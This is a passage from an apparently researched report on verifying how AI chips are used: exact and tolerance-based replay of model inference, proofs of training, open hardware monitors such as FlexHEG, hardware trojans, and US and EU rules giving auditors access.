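With this information, Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For one main part of a small model, Qwen3-4B, its results matched those of four types of Nvidia GPU bit for bit. For the other main part, attention, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched in a test on a 4,000-token text. The method did not work for some Hopper kernels from a family called nvjet, which cuBLAS sometimes uses for texts of fewer than 250 tokens.

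Exact replay can also use rounding errors as evidence of undeclared work. If an operator slips an undeclared request into a batch of declared ones, the batch size changes, and the rounding of the declared answers may change with it. In an approximate check, the difference would probably pass as noise. This works only in some cases. Batch size stopped affecting how the model processed prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens. DeepSeek's V4 models use kernels that give the same result for any batch size, which makes replay easier but removes this evidence.

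### The objection from closed vendor code

One commenter on Cankaya's draft of the wider system argued that exact replay is far too demanding because every part of the software has to behave repeatably at once, including the mathematical libraries, the communication between chips, the compiler and the data pipeline. Much of it is "closed-vendor code you can't determinize yourself", and any update could stop the replay from matching the original run. The commenter argued that the burden would fall on honest and dishonest operators alike, and that serious work would move to hardware that nobody monitors.

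Cankaya replied that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that the auditor needs to know little more than the order of additions. The commenter accepted this for inference but not for training, where repeatable results aren't the default and each step depends on the previous one.

The experiments support Cankaya on inference, at least for open models on Nvidia chips. The point about updates is harder to dismiss, because the catalogue describes particular versions of cuBLAS on particular chips and someone has to check it again whenever Nvidia changes the library. Nvidia could make this checking unnecessary by publishing the order of additions for each kernel.

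### Checks that allow for rounding

An auditor can instead accept small differences and measure them. Karvonen and colleagues' main method, Token-DiFR, does this using the sampling seed. The model gives every candidate token a score. A common sampling method then adds a random number to each score and picks the token with the highest total. An auditor with the same seed gets the same random numbers, so the two sides can pick different tokens only if their scores differ.

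When the operator's token differs from the one with the highest total on the auditor's machine, the auditor measures the gap between the two tokens' totals on that machine. Rounding could easily explain a gap between 8.31 and 8.30, but almost certainly not one between 8.31 and 5.20. The auditor averages these gaps over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest.

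The team tested this on three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using about a million tokens for each set-up. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly. After 300 tokens, the test could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the full version almost perfectly. This matters for audits of compute use because a compressed model needs less hardware, so an operator could declare the full version, run the compressed one and use the spare chips for something else. A smaller change, storing only the model's working memory in 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

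Results were weaker when the auditor had to accept several honest set-ups at once. For the largest model, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the standard test couldn't reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. One honest set-up also produced differences about as large as those from the 8-bit working memory. The team left that set-up out of the main comparison and said that users have to decide which differences to accept. An auditor would have to decide this in advance, and an operator could argue for a generous limit.

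A second method, Activation-DiFR, compares short fingerprints of the numbers inside the model and needed only two tokens to detect 4-bit compression. But a matching fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text. An operator could run any text through the declared model once and get a valid fingerprint.

Rinberg and colleagues used similar scores to limit how much stolen data an operator could hide in a model's answers. For a 30-billion-parameter model, their detector cut the hidden data to less than 0.5 per cent of the information in the answers, so stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is less clear, because the abstract gives it as below 10^-2 (1 per cent) and the introduction as 10^-2 per cent, a hundred times lower.

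Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, show how quickly such errors add up. They ran four open models honestly and counted how often the rerun disagreed:

| Model | Tokens that differed | Answers with at least one difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 74.8% |
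| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 87.2% |

An auditor who required a perfect match would fail at least two in five honest answers. The team also tested Rinberg and colleagues' rule by raising an alarm at the first token the rule classed as dangerous. This flagged at least 98 per cent of honest streams of 250 answers. Rinberg and colleagues hadn't said how to combine results over time, so the finding is evidence against using the rule that way but doesn't refute their limit on leaks.

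Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that rises when large gaps occur more often than in honest runs and falls otherwise. They set the alarm so that the chance of accusing an honest operator is at most 1 per cent, however long the monitoring lasts. In their tests, no honest stream set it off. The alarm detected a simple attempt to leak data after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. On the last two models in the table, a slower leak by someone who knew the seed almost always went undetected for 250 answers. Both models use only some of their parameters for each token, as most leading models do, but four models are too few to show that this caused the missed leaks.

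The 1 per cent guarantee holds only if the honest runs used for comparison match the operator's model, software and mix of requests. If any of these changes, the auditor may have to make new honest runs. The auditor should make them on machines it trusts, because an operator that supplied its own runs could exaggerate the normal differences.

### Replaying training

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", a way to check training by replaying parts of it. The developer saves checkpoints and a record of the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the intervals, starting with those where the model changed most, and accepts a result that is close enough to the saved checkpoint. Other researchers soon found ways to use this tolerance to forge a record with less computation than training requires.

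In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud proposed "proof of training data", which checks whether a model came from the data its developer declared. It repeats some intervals of the training and also uses a model's tendency to predict data it has just trained on slightly better than other data. If a checkpoint shows no sign of this for the batch that supposedly came just before it, the record is suspect.

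Later work tried to remove the differences instead of tolerating them. In 2024, Megha Srivastava, Simran Arora and Dan Boneh had the trainer use extra precision and record how it rounded borderline results, so that a verifier with a different type of GPU could repeat the training exactly. They showed this for models with up to 117 million parameters, over a thousand times smaller than DeepSeek-V3. For large models, Cankaya notes that some widely used training kernels still add results in whatever order they arrive. Repeatable versions of these kernels exist, and DeepSeek uses them to make training more stable.

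Training is also much more expensive to sample. Dividing the earlier 60-day run on 10,000 H100s into 10,000 intervals would make each just under nine minutes long. Repeating 300 of them would take 432,000 chip-hours, or 180 days on 100 H100s. With a million intervals, the same number of checks would take less than two days, but the developer would have to save a million checkpoints. At about 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a 200-billion-parameter model takes up 2.4 terabytes, so a million would need 2,400 petabytes, compared with 24 petabytes for 10,000.

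As the commenter points out, each step depends on the last. Sampling is still possible, but this makes it resource-intensive. Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on tests of finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

### What a matching rerun proves

A match is evidence that the declared model produces the declared result from the declared inputs, which is subgoal 1.A in Baker and colleagues' scheme. With a large enough random sample, the auditor can extend this conclusion to nearly all the declared work.

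Replay doesn't prove that nothing else ran. An operator could record every customer's answer truthfully and still train a secret model on chips that appear in no record. Replay also doesn't show when or where the work took place, although exact rounding can reveal the type of chip. To show that the records are complete, the auditor still has to account for the chips' hours and electricity. Replay makes that accounting much more reliable because the operator can no longer invent work to explain busy chips.

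### Finding chips and a place to run the test

The simplest way to get comparable rounding is to use the same model of chip. An auditor in a rival country may not be able to buy one under export rules, and may not trust one that the operator supplies. Cankaya suggests giving an untrusted chip the inputs but not the declared result, then using a small trusted device to compare the chip's output with that result. The chip can't copy a result it hasn't received, so it has to do the calculation.

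If no suitable chip is available, the auditor could imitate one on ordinary processors. Cankaya's figures imply that about 30 server processors could check 3,200 answers of average length a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters. This estimate assumes a tenfold slowdown from the imitation, but the real slowdown may be larger. Checking 3,200 answers would give a 96 per cent chance of catching an operator that falsified 0.1 per cent of its answers.

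The auditor and the operator also have to decide where to put the facility. If every data centre has its own, the data never leaves the site, but there are more rooms to guard. A shared facility is easier to protect but needs a secure way to move the data. Apparent faults are also a risk, because each deliberate wrong answer could leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree how many faults to allow.

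For openly published models, an outsider can do a limited test without any facility. The auditor sends requests to the operator like any customer, with random sampling turned off, and checks the answers against its own copy of the model. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The test can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest operator could handle these requests correctly and cheat on the rest.

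Zero-knowledge proofs, which let the operator prove mathematically that it did a calculation without revealing the data, could eventually make the facility unnecessary. In one system that Cankaya describes, an A100 took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens. Ten A100s could produce about 1,100 proofs a day, enough to rule out with 95 per cent confidence that more than 0.28 per cent of the declared work is false. But these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, so their results can differ slightly from those of the GPU that did the original work. To prove the GPU's exact result, the operator would have to include every rounding step in the proof, which Cankaya describes as an unsolved problem.

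## Open interfaces and open hardware designs

Publishing the order of additions in cuBLAS would help an auditor who re-runs work on Nvidia chips, but not one who suspects the chips contain a hidden circuit. People use "open" for remedies to both problems and for two other things.

### Four meanings of "open"

| What is open | What it lets an auditor do | Audit problem it solves | What can still go wrong |
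|---|---|---|---|
| The interface | Write a tool that reads from the component | Dependence on the vendor's software | The component may report false figures |
| The source code | Read how a program arrives at a figure | Unclear definitions, such as an averaging period | The machine may be running a different program |
| The firmware, if the owner can rebuild and install it | Ask the operator to run a version the auditor has reviewed | Doubt about which code the vendor's binary came from | The operator can install an altered version |
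| The chip design | Compare the design with a finished chip | Hidden circuits | The comparison destroys the chip and can miss small changes |

Letting owners install their own firmware helps auditors who distrust the vendor but creates a risk for auditors who distrust the operator. Nvidia's signature on its GPU firmware stops an operator from secretly changing how the chip counts its own activity. Petrie and Aarne suggest a compromise in which a chip accepts new firmware only if enough parties on a fixed list have signed it, for example two out of three governments. No party could then change the code alone, and each could read it before signing.

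### Reading a server without the vendor's tools

Redfish is a public standard for managing servers over a network. The DMTF, an industry body, first released it in 2015. A program sends a request to the server's management controller over a secure web connection and gets back text with named fields. An auditor could write a script to retrieve the processors' models and serial numbers, the firmware versions and the power each supply unit draws. The large server makers support Redfish, and Nvidia documents a Redfish interface for its DGX H100 servers.

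Redfish readings from a server's management controller bypass the driver, NVML and the server's operating system, so an auditor can compare them with the operator's DCGM logs. The two will disagree if the operator has edited only the logs. But the controller gets a GPU's power reading from the GPU, so an error in Nvidia's sensor will appear in both. Readings from the power supplies are more useful, because other companies often make the power supplies. The operator administers the controller and could tamper with it too. Vendors can also add their own fields to Redfish, and the standard doesn't define what those fields mean.

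SPDM, another DMTF standard, defines the messages that one component sends to request another's identity certificates and signed hashes of its firmware. The H100's attestation report uses this format, so an auditor can use the public specification to write a program that checks it. Some servers also let the auditor request the report through Redfish, without using the driver. However, SPDM lets the vendor decide which piece of firmware each hash covers, and the reference values still come from Nvidia.

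If the management controller runs OpenBMC, the auditor can read the code that turns a sensor's signal into a number in a Redfish reply. Nvidia maintains a public version of OpenBMC for its own platforms. Whether a hardware owner can install their own build of OpenBMC depends on which signing keys the controller accepts.

Some servers let the owner replace the whole controller. Petrie and Aarne describe DC-SCM, a standard for plug-in management modules. Nvidia's NVL72 racks take a slightly smaller module with the same electrical connections. An auditor's module could read the board's power use and perhaps the GPUs' memory. But because it would sit off the main data path, an operator could more easily feed it false data.

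Specifications generally become more open further from the chip. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, links between servers have more open specifications than links between chips and carry far less data, so outside instruments are easier to fit there. However, the links between servers also reveal less about the work being done.

### OpenTitan and Caliptra

A root of trust is the component that checks a machine's first firmware and protects the key that signs its reports. On an H100, Nvidia's closed security processors do this. OpenTitan and Caliptra are roots of trust with public designs.

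OpenTitan is an open design for a complete small chip. Google and lowRISC, a British non-profit, launched the project in 2019 and publish its circuit description, firmware and tests. In February 2025, Google announced that production chips from the manufacturer Nuvoton were on the way. The chip's owner can install its own firmware, which runs after a first stage that the chip's maker signs. In an AI server, an OpenTitan chip could report which firmware the machine started with, but not what the GPUs were computing. An auditor could read the code that produces this report.

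Caliptra, the component that NCC Group reviewed for Microsoft, is a block that companies build into larger chips, such as processors and GPUs. It signs hashes of the first firmware that the larger chip loads. Nvidia helped develop Caliptra, but a given Nvidia GPU may not contain it. Hopper and Blackwell GPUs start up through Nvidia's own FSP. If a future accelerator used Caliptra, an auditor could read the design of the part that signs the hashes, but the hashed firmware could still be closed.

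A public circuit description is also several steps away from a finished chip. HiPEAC's *cybersecurity integrity of hardware supply chains* describes how a design house turns the description into a physical layout, a foundry uses the layout to make a mask and then the chip, and an assembly plant packages the chip. Someone could alter the design at any of these steps. To look for alterations under a microscope, an auditor needs the layout, which normally includes confidential material from the foundry. OpenTitan's public files don't include that material.

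### An open monitor next to a closed chip

None of these projects monitors the work that an accelerator does. Petrie and colleagues want to do this with flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Their design, which they wrote up for the British research agency ARIA, has three main parts:

- A **guarantee processor** checks the accelerator's work against agreed rules and signs the result. It might certify that a model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train without revealing the exact figure.
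- An **interlock** sits on the path that data and instructions take into and out of the accelerator.
- A **secure enclosure** around all of this prevents or reveals tampering.

The accelerator itself can stay closed, but Petrie and colleagues call for the guarantee processor to be open source and name OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points.

An interlock closer to the chip can monitor more of its data traffic but has to work faster. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory, 900 with other GPUs over NVLink and 128 with the rest of the server. Ideally, the interlock would encrypt this data so that only approved chips could read it. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encryption would take computing power equal to about 11 per cent of the H100's capacity at the memory connection, 3 per cent at NVLink and 0.5 per cent at the server connection.

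One proposal is to put the interlock preferably in the network card, because data centres can already replace that card with another company's product. But NVLink traffic doesn't pass through the network card, so the 72 GPUs in an NVL72 rack could exchange results without the interlock detecting them. The interlock would presumably have to treat the whole rack as one large chip.

The enclosure has to keep probes out while letting up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip. If the aim is only to verify past work, the enclosure just has to show traces of tampering that inspectors can find. If the device also has to enforce rules, the enclosure must respond to a break-in, for example by erasing its keys or destroying the accelerator. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the American standard for such protection. They think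 a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

### Counting operations across several chips

Suppose a treaty caps each model at 10^26 FLOP. A developer could split a larger training run into parts and declare them as unrelated jobs. Petrie and Aarne's solution is to attach a record to all data, showing how much computing could have influenced it:

1. Every accelerator restarts, which clears its memory. Its interlock creates a new session number and sets its FLOP count to zero.
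2. The interlock increases the count as its accelerator works.
3. When the accelerator sends data to another one, the interlock sends its full log first. The log has a separate count for each accelerator that has contributed.
4. The receiving interlock adds any accelerators missing from its own log. For those already listed, it keeps the higher count.
5. When data leaves the cluster, it carries a signed certificate with the log.

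Here is what happens when accelerator A does 2,000 operations, B uses the result in 1,000 more, and B then sends its answer back to A:

| Event | A's log | B's log |
|---|---|---|
| A does 2,000 operations | A: 2,000 | B: 0 |
| A sends its result to B | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 0 |
| B does 1,000 operations | A: 2,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |
| B sends its result to A | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 | A: 2,000, B: 1,000 |

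A's log now adds up to 3,000, the correct total. If each accelerator kept only one running total, A would add B's 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. Separate counts take more space, but a log for a million accelerators would need only about 30 megabytes.

A cheating developer could save a half-trained model, bring it back disguised as new training data and restart the compute count from zero. To prevent this, the interlocks would hash all incoming data and require either an auditor's approval or proof that the data had existed for some minimum time, such as three months. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, a developer would need ten runs to reach 10^27. The nine three-month waits between runs would take at least 27 months (Petrie and Aarne say 30).

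Step 2 is harder than it looks. Petrie and Aarne assume the interlock has a count of the operations its own accelerator has done. They suggest getting this count from performance counters, the programs sent to the chip or its power use. Nvidia's counters are closed, so an open monitor that relied on them would only add up closed readings.

In a more ambitious version of FlexHEG, the guarantee processor recomputes random parts of the accelerator's results. The processor would ideally be as fast as one of the 192 streaming multiprocessors on a Blackwell chip, and it would need to read the accelerator's memory. Nvidia allows other companies' devices to read this memory, but its confidential computing mode blocked them when Petrie and Aarne wrote their study. Petrie and Aarne also warn that a skilled operator might be able to falsify what the processor reads.

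### Existing processors and prototypes

Building monitors into new accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would take one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI.

Partly for this reason, Petrie and colleagues want companies to open-source existing modules, such as Nvidia's GPU System Processor (GSP). The GSP has access to the whole GPU, including its memory controllers, and is hard to tamper with because it is on the same piece of silicon. New firmware could in principle turn it into a guarantee processor on GPUs already in use. Nvidia would have to sign that firmware, and Petrie and Aarne expect it to be harder for outsiders to check than firmware on a dedicated open chip. Even without FlexHEG, an auditor who could read the GSP's source code would no longer need to work out by experiment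 how it averages power readings.

Prototypes are still far from the full design. Petrie and Aarne mention one that takes high-resolution power measurements, which makes it more like a power meter than an interlock. They also describe software from the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab that uses existing attestation features to sign a record of how a model was trained. An auditor could use such a record now, but the record relies on closed processors.

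*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, by Ammann and Dalrymple, proposes a three-year public research programme costing about $30 million. The programme would produce a prototype that works in a realistic setting, which industry would then turn into a product. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027. They thought a dedicated project could deploy it in two to four years if it proved easy to integrate, so a project that began when their study appeared in April 2025 would finish in April 2027 at the earliest.

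### Whether rival states could trust the same chip

For FlexHEG to work between rival states, both have to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest several ways to build that trust:

- Inspectors could select finished chips at random, scan them and compare them with the public design.
- The monitor could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure should make physical changes easier to spot, and a saboteur at the factory couldn't easily predict which part would do what.
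- Each device could contain three processors from different manufacturers and follow the majority.

Cankaya thinks researchers should give this kind of chip a very low priority because it may have hidden flaws. The main worry is hardware trojans, malicious changes to a chip's circuits. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how to weaken a random number generator based on Intel's design by changing only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. The numbers still passed standard tests for randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change could guess them far more easily. A trojan like this in a guarantee processor could let a state forge its signatures.

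Trojans are hard but not always impossible to find. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues detected dopant changes with an electron microscope after removing a chip's upper layers. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues made 40 changes to the design files of four finished chips, then tried to find them by comparing the files with microscope images of the chips. They found 37, and the three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometres. An H100's features are much smaller. This suggests making the guarantee processor as a small chip with an older manufacturing process, which FlexHEG allows. Researchers are also still looking for new ways to build trojans. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), for example, examines how suitable the standard building blocks of chips are for trojans.

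Checking more chips doesn't help if the scan can't detect the alteration. A large enough random sample will probably include an altered chip, but that chip will still pass.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to protect chips from design through manufacturing and finds that no single one is sufficient. Cankaya and colleagues use this finding to argue for their network taps, which don't need a processor that both sides trust. The attacks they cite from the survey include malicious circuits in components bought from other companies, dopant changes, and swapping one piece of silicon for another inside a package, none of which a software update can repair.

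However, Ilhan and colleagues conclude that chipmaking needs several layers of defence, not that verification is hopeless. FlexHEG's designers also propose combining several checks. Cankaya and colleagues accept that transparent designs and supply chains could make their system safer.

The three processors in a FlexHEG device resemble the three sets of machines in Cankaya's verification room, but the processors would sit next to every accelerator or group of accelerators. Petrie and Aarne warn that a compromised guarantee processor could sabotage the accelerator it monitors. They also acknowledge that a state involved in the design could plant a flaw that other states would struggle to find. They would consider the system successful if cheaters usually lost more than they gained, and they treat inspections and intelligence services as further safeguards.

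Cankaya has the stronger case for a treaty that hostile states need within months, because nobody has yet shown that both sides can trust a chip. The objection matters less for a national regulator that mainly wants to catch companies, because a company would find it much harder than a state to corrupt a foundry, and the regulator could choose the manufacturer.

### Vendors' reasons for secrecy

A vendor reveals very little about its trade secrets by defining what a counter counts, more by publishing firmware source code, and the most by publishing a chip's layout. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists trade secrets among companies' likely concerns and calls for rules on who may see sensitive information and what they may do with it. Petrie and Aarne would address this concern by opening only a separate guarantee processor, which needs little information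 about the accelerator.

Nvidia has published the full design of one accelerator, NVDLA, which is small and runs trained models. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (2026) uses it as a case study. But when Nvidia opened its kernel driver, it kept the GSP's firmware closed, so it may consider that code more sensitive.

Secrecy also gives a chip only limited protection, because others can reverse engineer its logic. *A Review of IC Logical Reverse Engineering Techniques* (Xu, Franck and Pagliarini, 2026) traces how the methods for doing this, which both attackers and defenders use, have progressed from manual inspection to machine learning. Recovering the logic of a whole H100, with its 80 billion transistors, would still be a huge task, so reverse engineering is a stronger argument for publishing the designs of small security components than for publishing those of entire GPUs.

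**Help to attackers.** Source code can show attackers where to look for flaws, but it also helps defenders. Reviewers with access to Huawei's source code found serious faults in it. Ammann and Dalrymple argue from experience in cybersecurity that "building securely means building openly". In 2022, the hacking group Lapsus$ stole source code and signing certificates from Nvidia. Soon afterwards, security researchers found malware that used the stolen certificates to pass as Nvidia software. A vendor can publish its source code without giving anyone its signing keys. The incident is limited evidence, and it doesn't prove that the stolen code was harmless, because attackers don't announce how they find flaws.

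The objection is stronger for physical protection. Petrie and Aarne note that makers of the most secure enclosures publish little about how the enclosures work, because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography. An open enclosure design would show an attacker which sensors to avoid. FlexHEG has a similar problem if it identifies forbidden jobs by their typical patterns. A developer who knows the test can keep changing a forbidden job until it passes.

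Nvidia has campaigned publicly against kill switches, and a FlexHEG device that disables a chip for breaking a rule would be one. A version that only verifies claims could instead leave the chip running and not sign false statements.

Vendors could also gain from better verification. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests that if governments could reliably see how chips were used, they might have less reason to extend export controls to more countries, which could let Nvidia sell more chips. Nvidia could also detect customers who train AI on large groups of gaming GPUs in breach of its terms. But the report also predicts that governments would need extremely high confidence in the technology before they relaxed existing controls.

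## The access an audit needs and who can grant it

Regardless of what vendors publish, an auditor needs entry to the data centre, access to the job logs and permission to connect a meter. Operators can grant most of this access, customers can grant some of the rest, and governments can compel both to provide it. How much access an auditor should request depends on the claim being audited.

### The least access for each kind of claim

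| Claim | Least access that would support it | Who holds it | Possible without the vendor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | A site visit with test programs on a random sample of servers, or a signed report from every chip | Operator | Yes for the sample. Signed reports need the vendor's certificates |
| Location | A site visit at short notice, or signed replies that the auditor times | Operator | Yes for the visit |
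| Quantity, as an upper limit | Inventory, dates of use and the chip's peak rate | Operator, vendor | Yes, if the auditor measures the peak rate on a similar chip |
| Quantity, more closely | Also activity counters or a power meter, or the model's size and number of training tokens | Operator, customer | Mostly, after tests of the counters |
| Customer | Allocation logs, contracts, payments and ownership records | Operator, customer, company registers | Yes |
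| Purpose | Recorded jobs to re-run, or a meter or tap for a rougher answer | Customer, operator | Mostly, though closed libraries complicate exact reruns |
| Completeness at a known site | Full inventory, all job logs, a read-only scheduler account and a power meter | Operator, electricity company | Mostly |
| Completeness everywhere else | Sales and delivery records for every chip of the kind | Vendor, server makers, customs | No |
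| The firmware never misreports | Source code and the tools to rebuild it | Vendor | No |
| The chip has no hidden circuit | The chip's layout, and samples to take apart | Vendor, foundry | No |

An auditor needs the vendor only for the items in the last three rows. Sales records differ from the other two because they would reveal Nvidia's customers and volumes, which Nvidia has commercial reasons to protect, but nothing about how a GPU works. For a completeness claim, a full list of buyers would be more useful to an auditor than the source code of the GPU's firmware.

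Full administrator rights don't appear in the table because an auditor can usually do without them. With an administrator's account, the auditor could run tests on any server, but could also read customers' data, and the operator could blame the auditor for a later outage. A read-only account on the scheduler's database gives most of the benefit. For anything else, the operator's staff can type the commands while the auditor watches, as long as the auditor chooses the server and the command. Neither arrangement lets the auditor see into jobs that use confidential computing, because even the operator's administrators can't.

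### Customer checks under the US remote access rule

Under the US rule on remote access, whether a licence is needed depends on what the chip seller knows about the data centre's customers. To show that it doesn't know of any Chinese or other restricted companies with access above the threshold, the seller has to obtain the data centre's checks on its customers and be able to give them to BIS, according to National Law Review. The checks have to cover who directly or indirectly owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses or can't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knows of such companies, unless the seller resolves the doubt before going ahead.

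Suppose a server maker wants to sell 600 B200s to a data centre in Japan that already rents 400 to a company registered in Singapore. About 334 B200s exceed the threshold, so the sale depends on who owns the tenant:

- If the data centre says the tenant's parent is Chinese, the server maker needs a licence.
- If the data centre won't say, the server maker also needs one, unless it can settle the question another way.
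- If the data centre says falsely that the owners are Singaporean, and nothing suggests otherwise, the server maker can ship without breaking the rule.

The presumption is valuable because it means an operator's silence, which normally proves nothing, can stop a sale. But the rule gives the seller a reason to ask questions and much less reason to test the answers, although "knowledge" in US export law includes awareness that something is highly probable.

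Sellers must warn buyers that they will need a licence if they later provide computing above the threshold to the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Chips already in a foreign data centre can therefore come under the rule when a new tenant arrives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) gives data centres 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue services that started before the rule. The stated penalty for missing the deadline is "future export restrictions".

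BIS expects sellers to keep records of these customer checks (The National Law Review, 2026). The records show who the tenants are, but BIS also needs the allocation logs to see how many chips each tenant could use.

BIS also reads the phrase "for an entity" broadly. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control applies where a seller has reason to know that a tenant from an unrestricted country is training models for a Chinese company. This moves the rule from the "customer" row of the table to the "purpose" row. A tenant could be entirely Singaporean-owned, with its data centre contracts in order, and still be running training jobs for someone in Shenzhen, so the data centre would have to ask the tenant whom it is working for.

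The rule now requires a licence for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. Sellers that use this exception must file monthly reports listing the parties, destination, product, processing performance, quantity and date. These reports are closer to an inventory, and BIS can compare them with what it finds on site, but a private auditor has no right to them.

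The rule has a large geographical gap because it covers only foreign data centres. The new text doesn't cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Texas.

The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its export rules, according to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). WilmerHale adds that BIS had supported a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. If a court agreed that BIS needed that authority, auditors could lose the access that depends on the rule.

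BIS also applies its new reading of the older control (the one with the 50 per cent test) to past sales, and it advises violators to come forward voluntarily. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about earlier deployments "contestable". Opening last year's job logs to an auditor could now incriminate an operator that thought it was acting lawfully, so the operator will probably want its lawyers to read them first.

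### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, concerns the identity and location of chips. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad, so that officials could tell whether someone had diverted them to a country such as China. FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes it in its *Action Alert* (2026) as requiring manufacturers to introduce technical security measures.

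The mechanism that the Chip Security Act would require could be outside the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, which defines the mechanism to include software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. One option is "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the buyer's approved site. A July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee also listed periodic certifications by companies with US headquarters. Another option is a "ping", in which the chip signals its location. The Commerce Department would choose which mechanism to require.

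This flexibility weakens the industry's main objection. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". None of that is true of an inventory, so the objection can only really be about pings, and Nvidia may have been more confident about those in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, said that when he discussed it with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has an interest in the answer, nobody put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. His account matters less now that Nvidia requires foreign neoclouds to run Fleet Intelligence, which can report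 where their chips are.

The ping is also the hardest option to evade, and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that it was the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). The ping would show where a chip was but couldn't switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before connecting.

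The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Chip Security Act by 11 November 2026 (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). On 3 December, congressional leaders gave the Act the last approval it needed to go into the final package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the text had changed little, but both chambers still had to pass the package. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so this one seems likely to pass.

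Even then, the March version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, which could cover only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. Nvidia's existing tool would be an obvious candidate.

The bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A chipmaker could meet this duty with closed firmware and a closed server, which would give an outside auditor another signed statement to check but no further insight into how the chip produced it. The Commerce Department could avoid this by approving only mechanisms with a published protocol, so that anyone with the operator's consent could repeat the check.

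### European law and the word "source code"

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider", usually the developer. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand the developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation must state the computing used for training, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. If this isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model "including source code". A developer that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions since August 2026.

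The source code in question is the model's. An official who doubts a declared utilisation of 25 per cent can demand the developer's training logs, but can't use Article 92 to demand the GPU's firmware source from Nvidia. (Nvidia also develops models, and has to answer questions about those like any other provider.) The Act leaves a similar gap when a developer rents its chips. The cloud company then holds the scheduler's records, but the Commission's powers under these articles don't extend to a company that only supplied the machines. A careful developer would write a right to those records into its rental contract.

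The Cyber Resilience Act applies much more directly to vendors, because it covers makers of hardware and software sold in the EU. From 11 December 2027, they must keep technical documentation on each product's design, development and handling of security flaws, along with a list of its software components. National market surveillance authorities can demand this documentation, but vendors don't have to publish it.

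The EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance also lets these authorities require access to embedded software when they need it to assess a product's compliance. They can inspect premises unannounced, buy samples under a false identity and reverse-engineer them. This gives them an express legal basis for taking GPU firmware apart, whereas an ordinary auditor would have to worry about licence terms and copyright.

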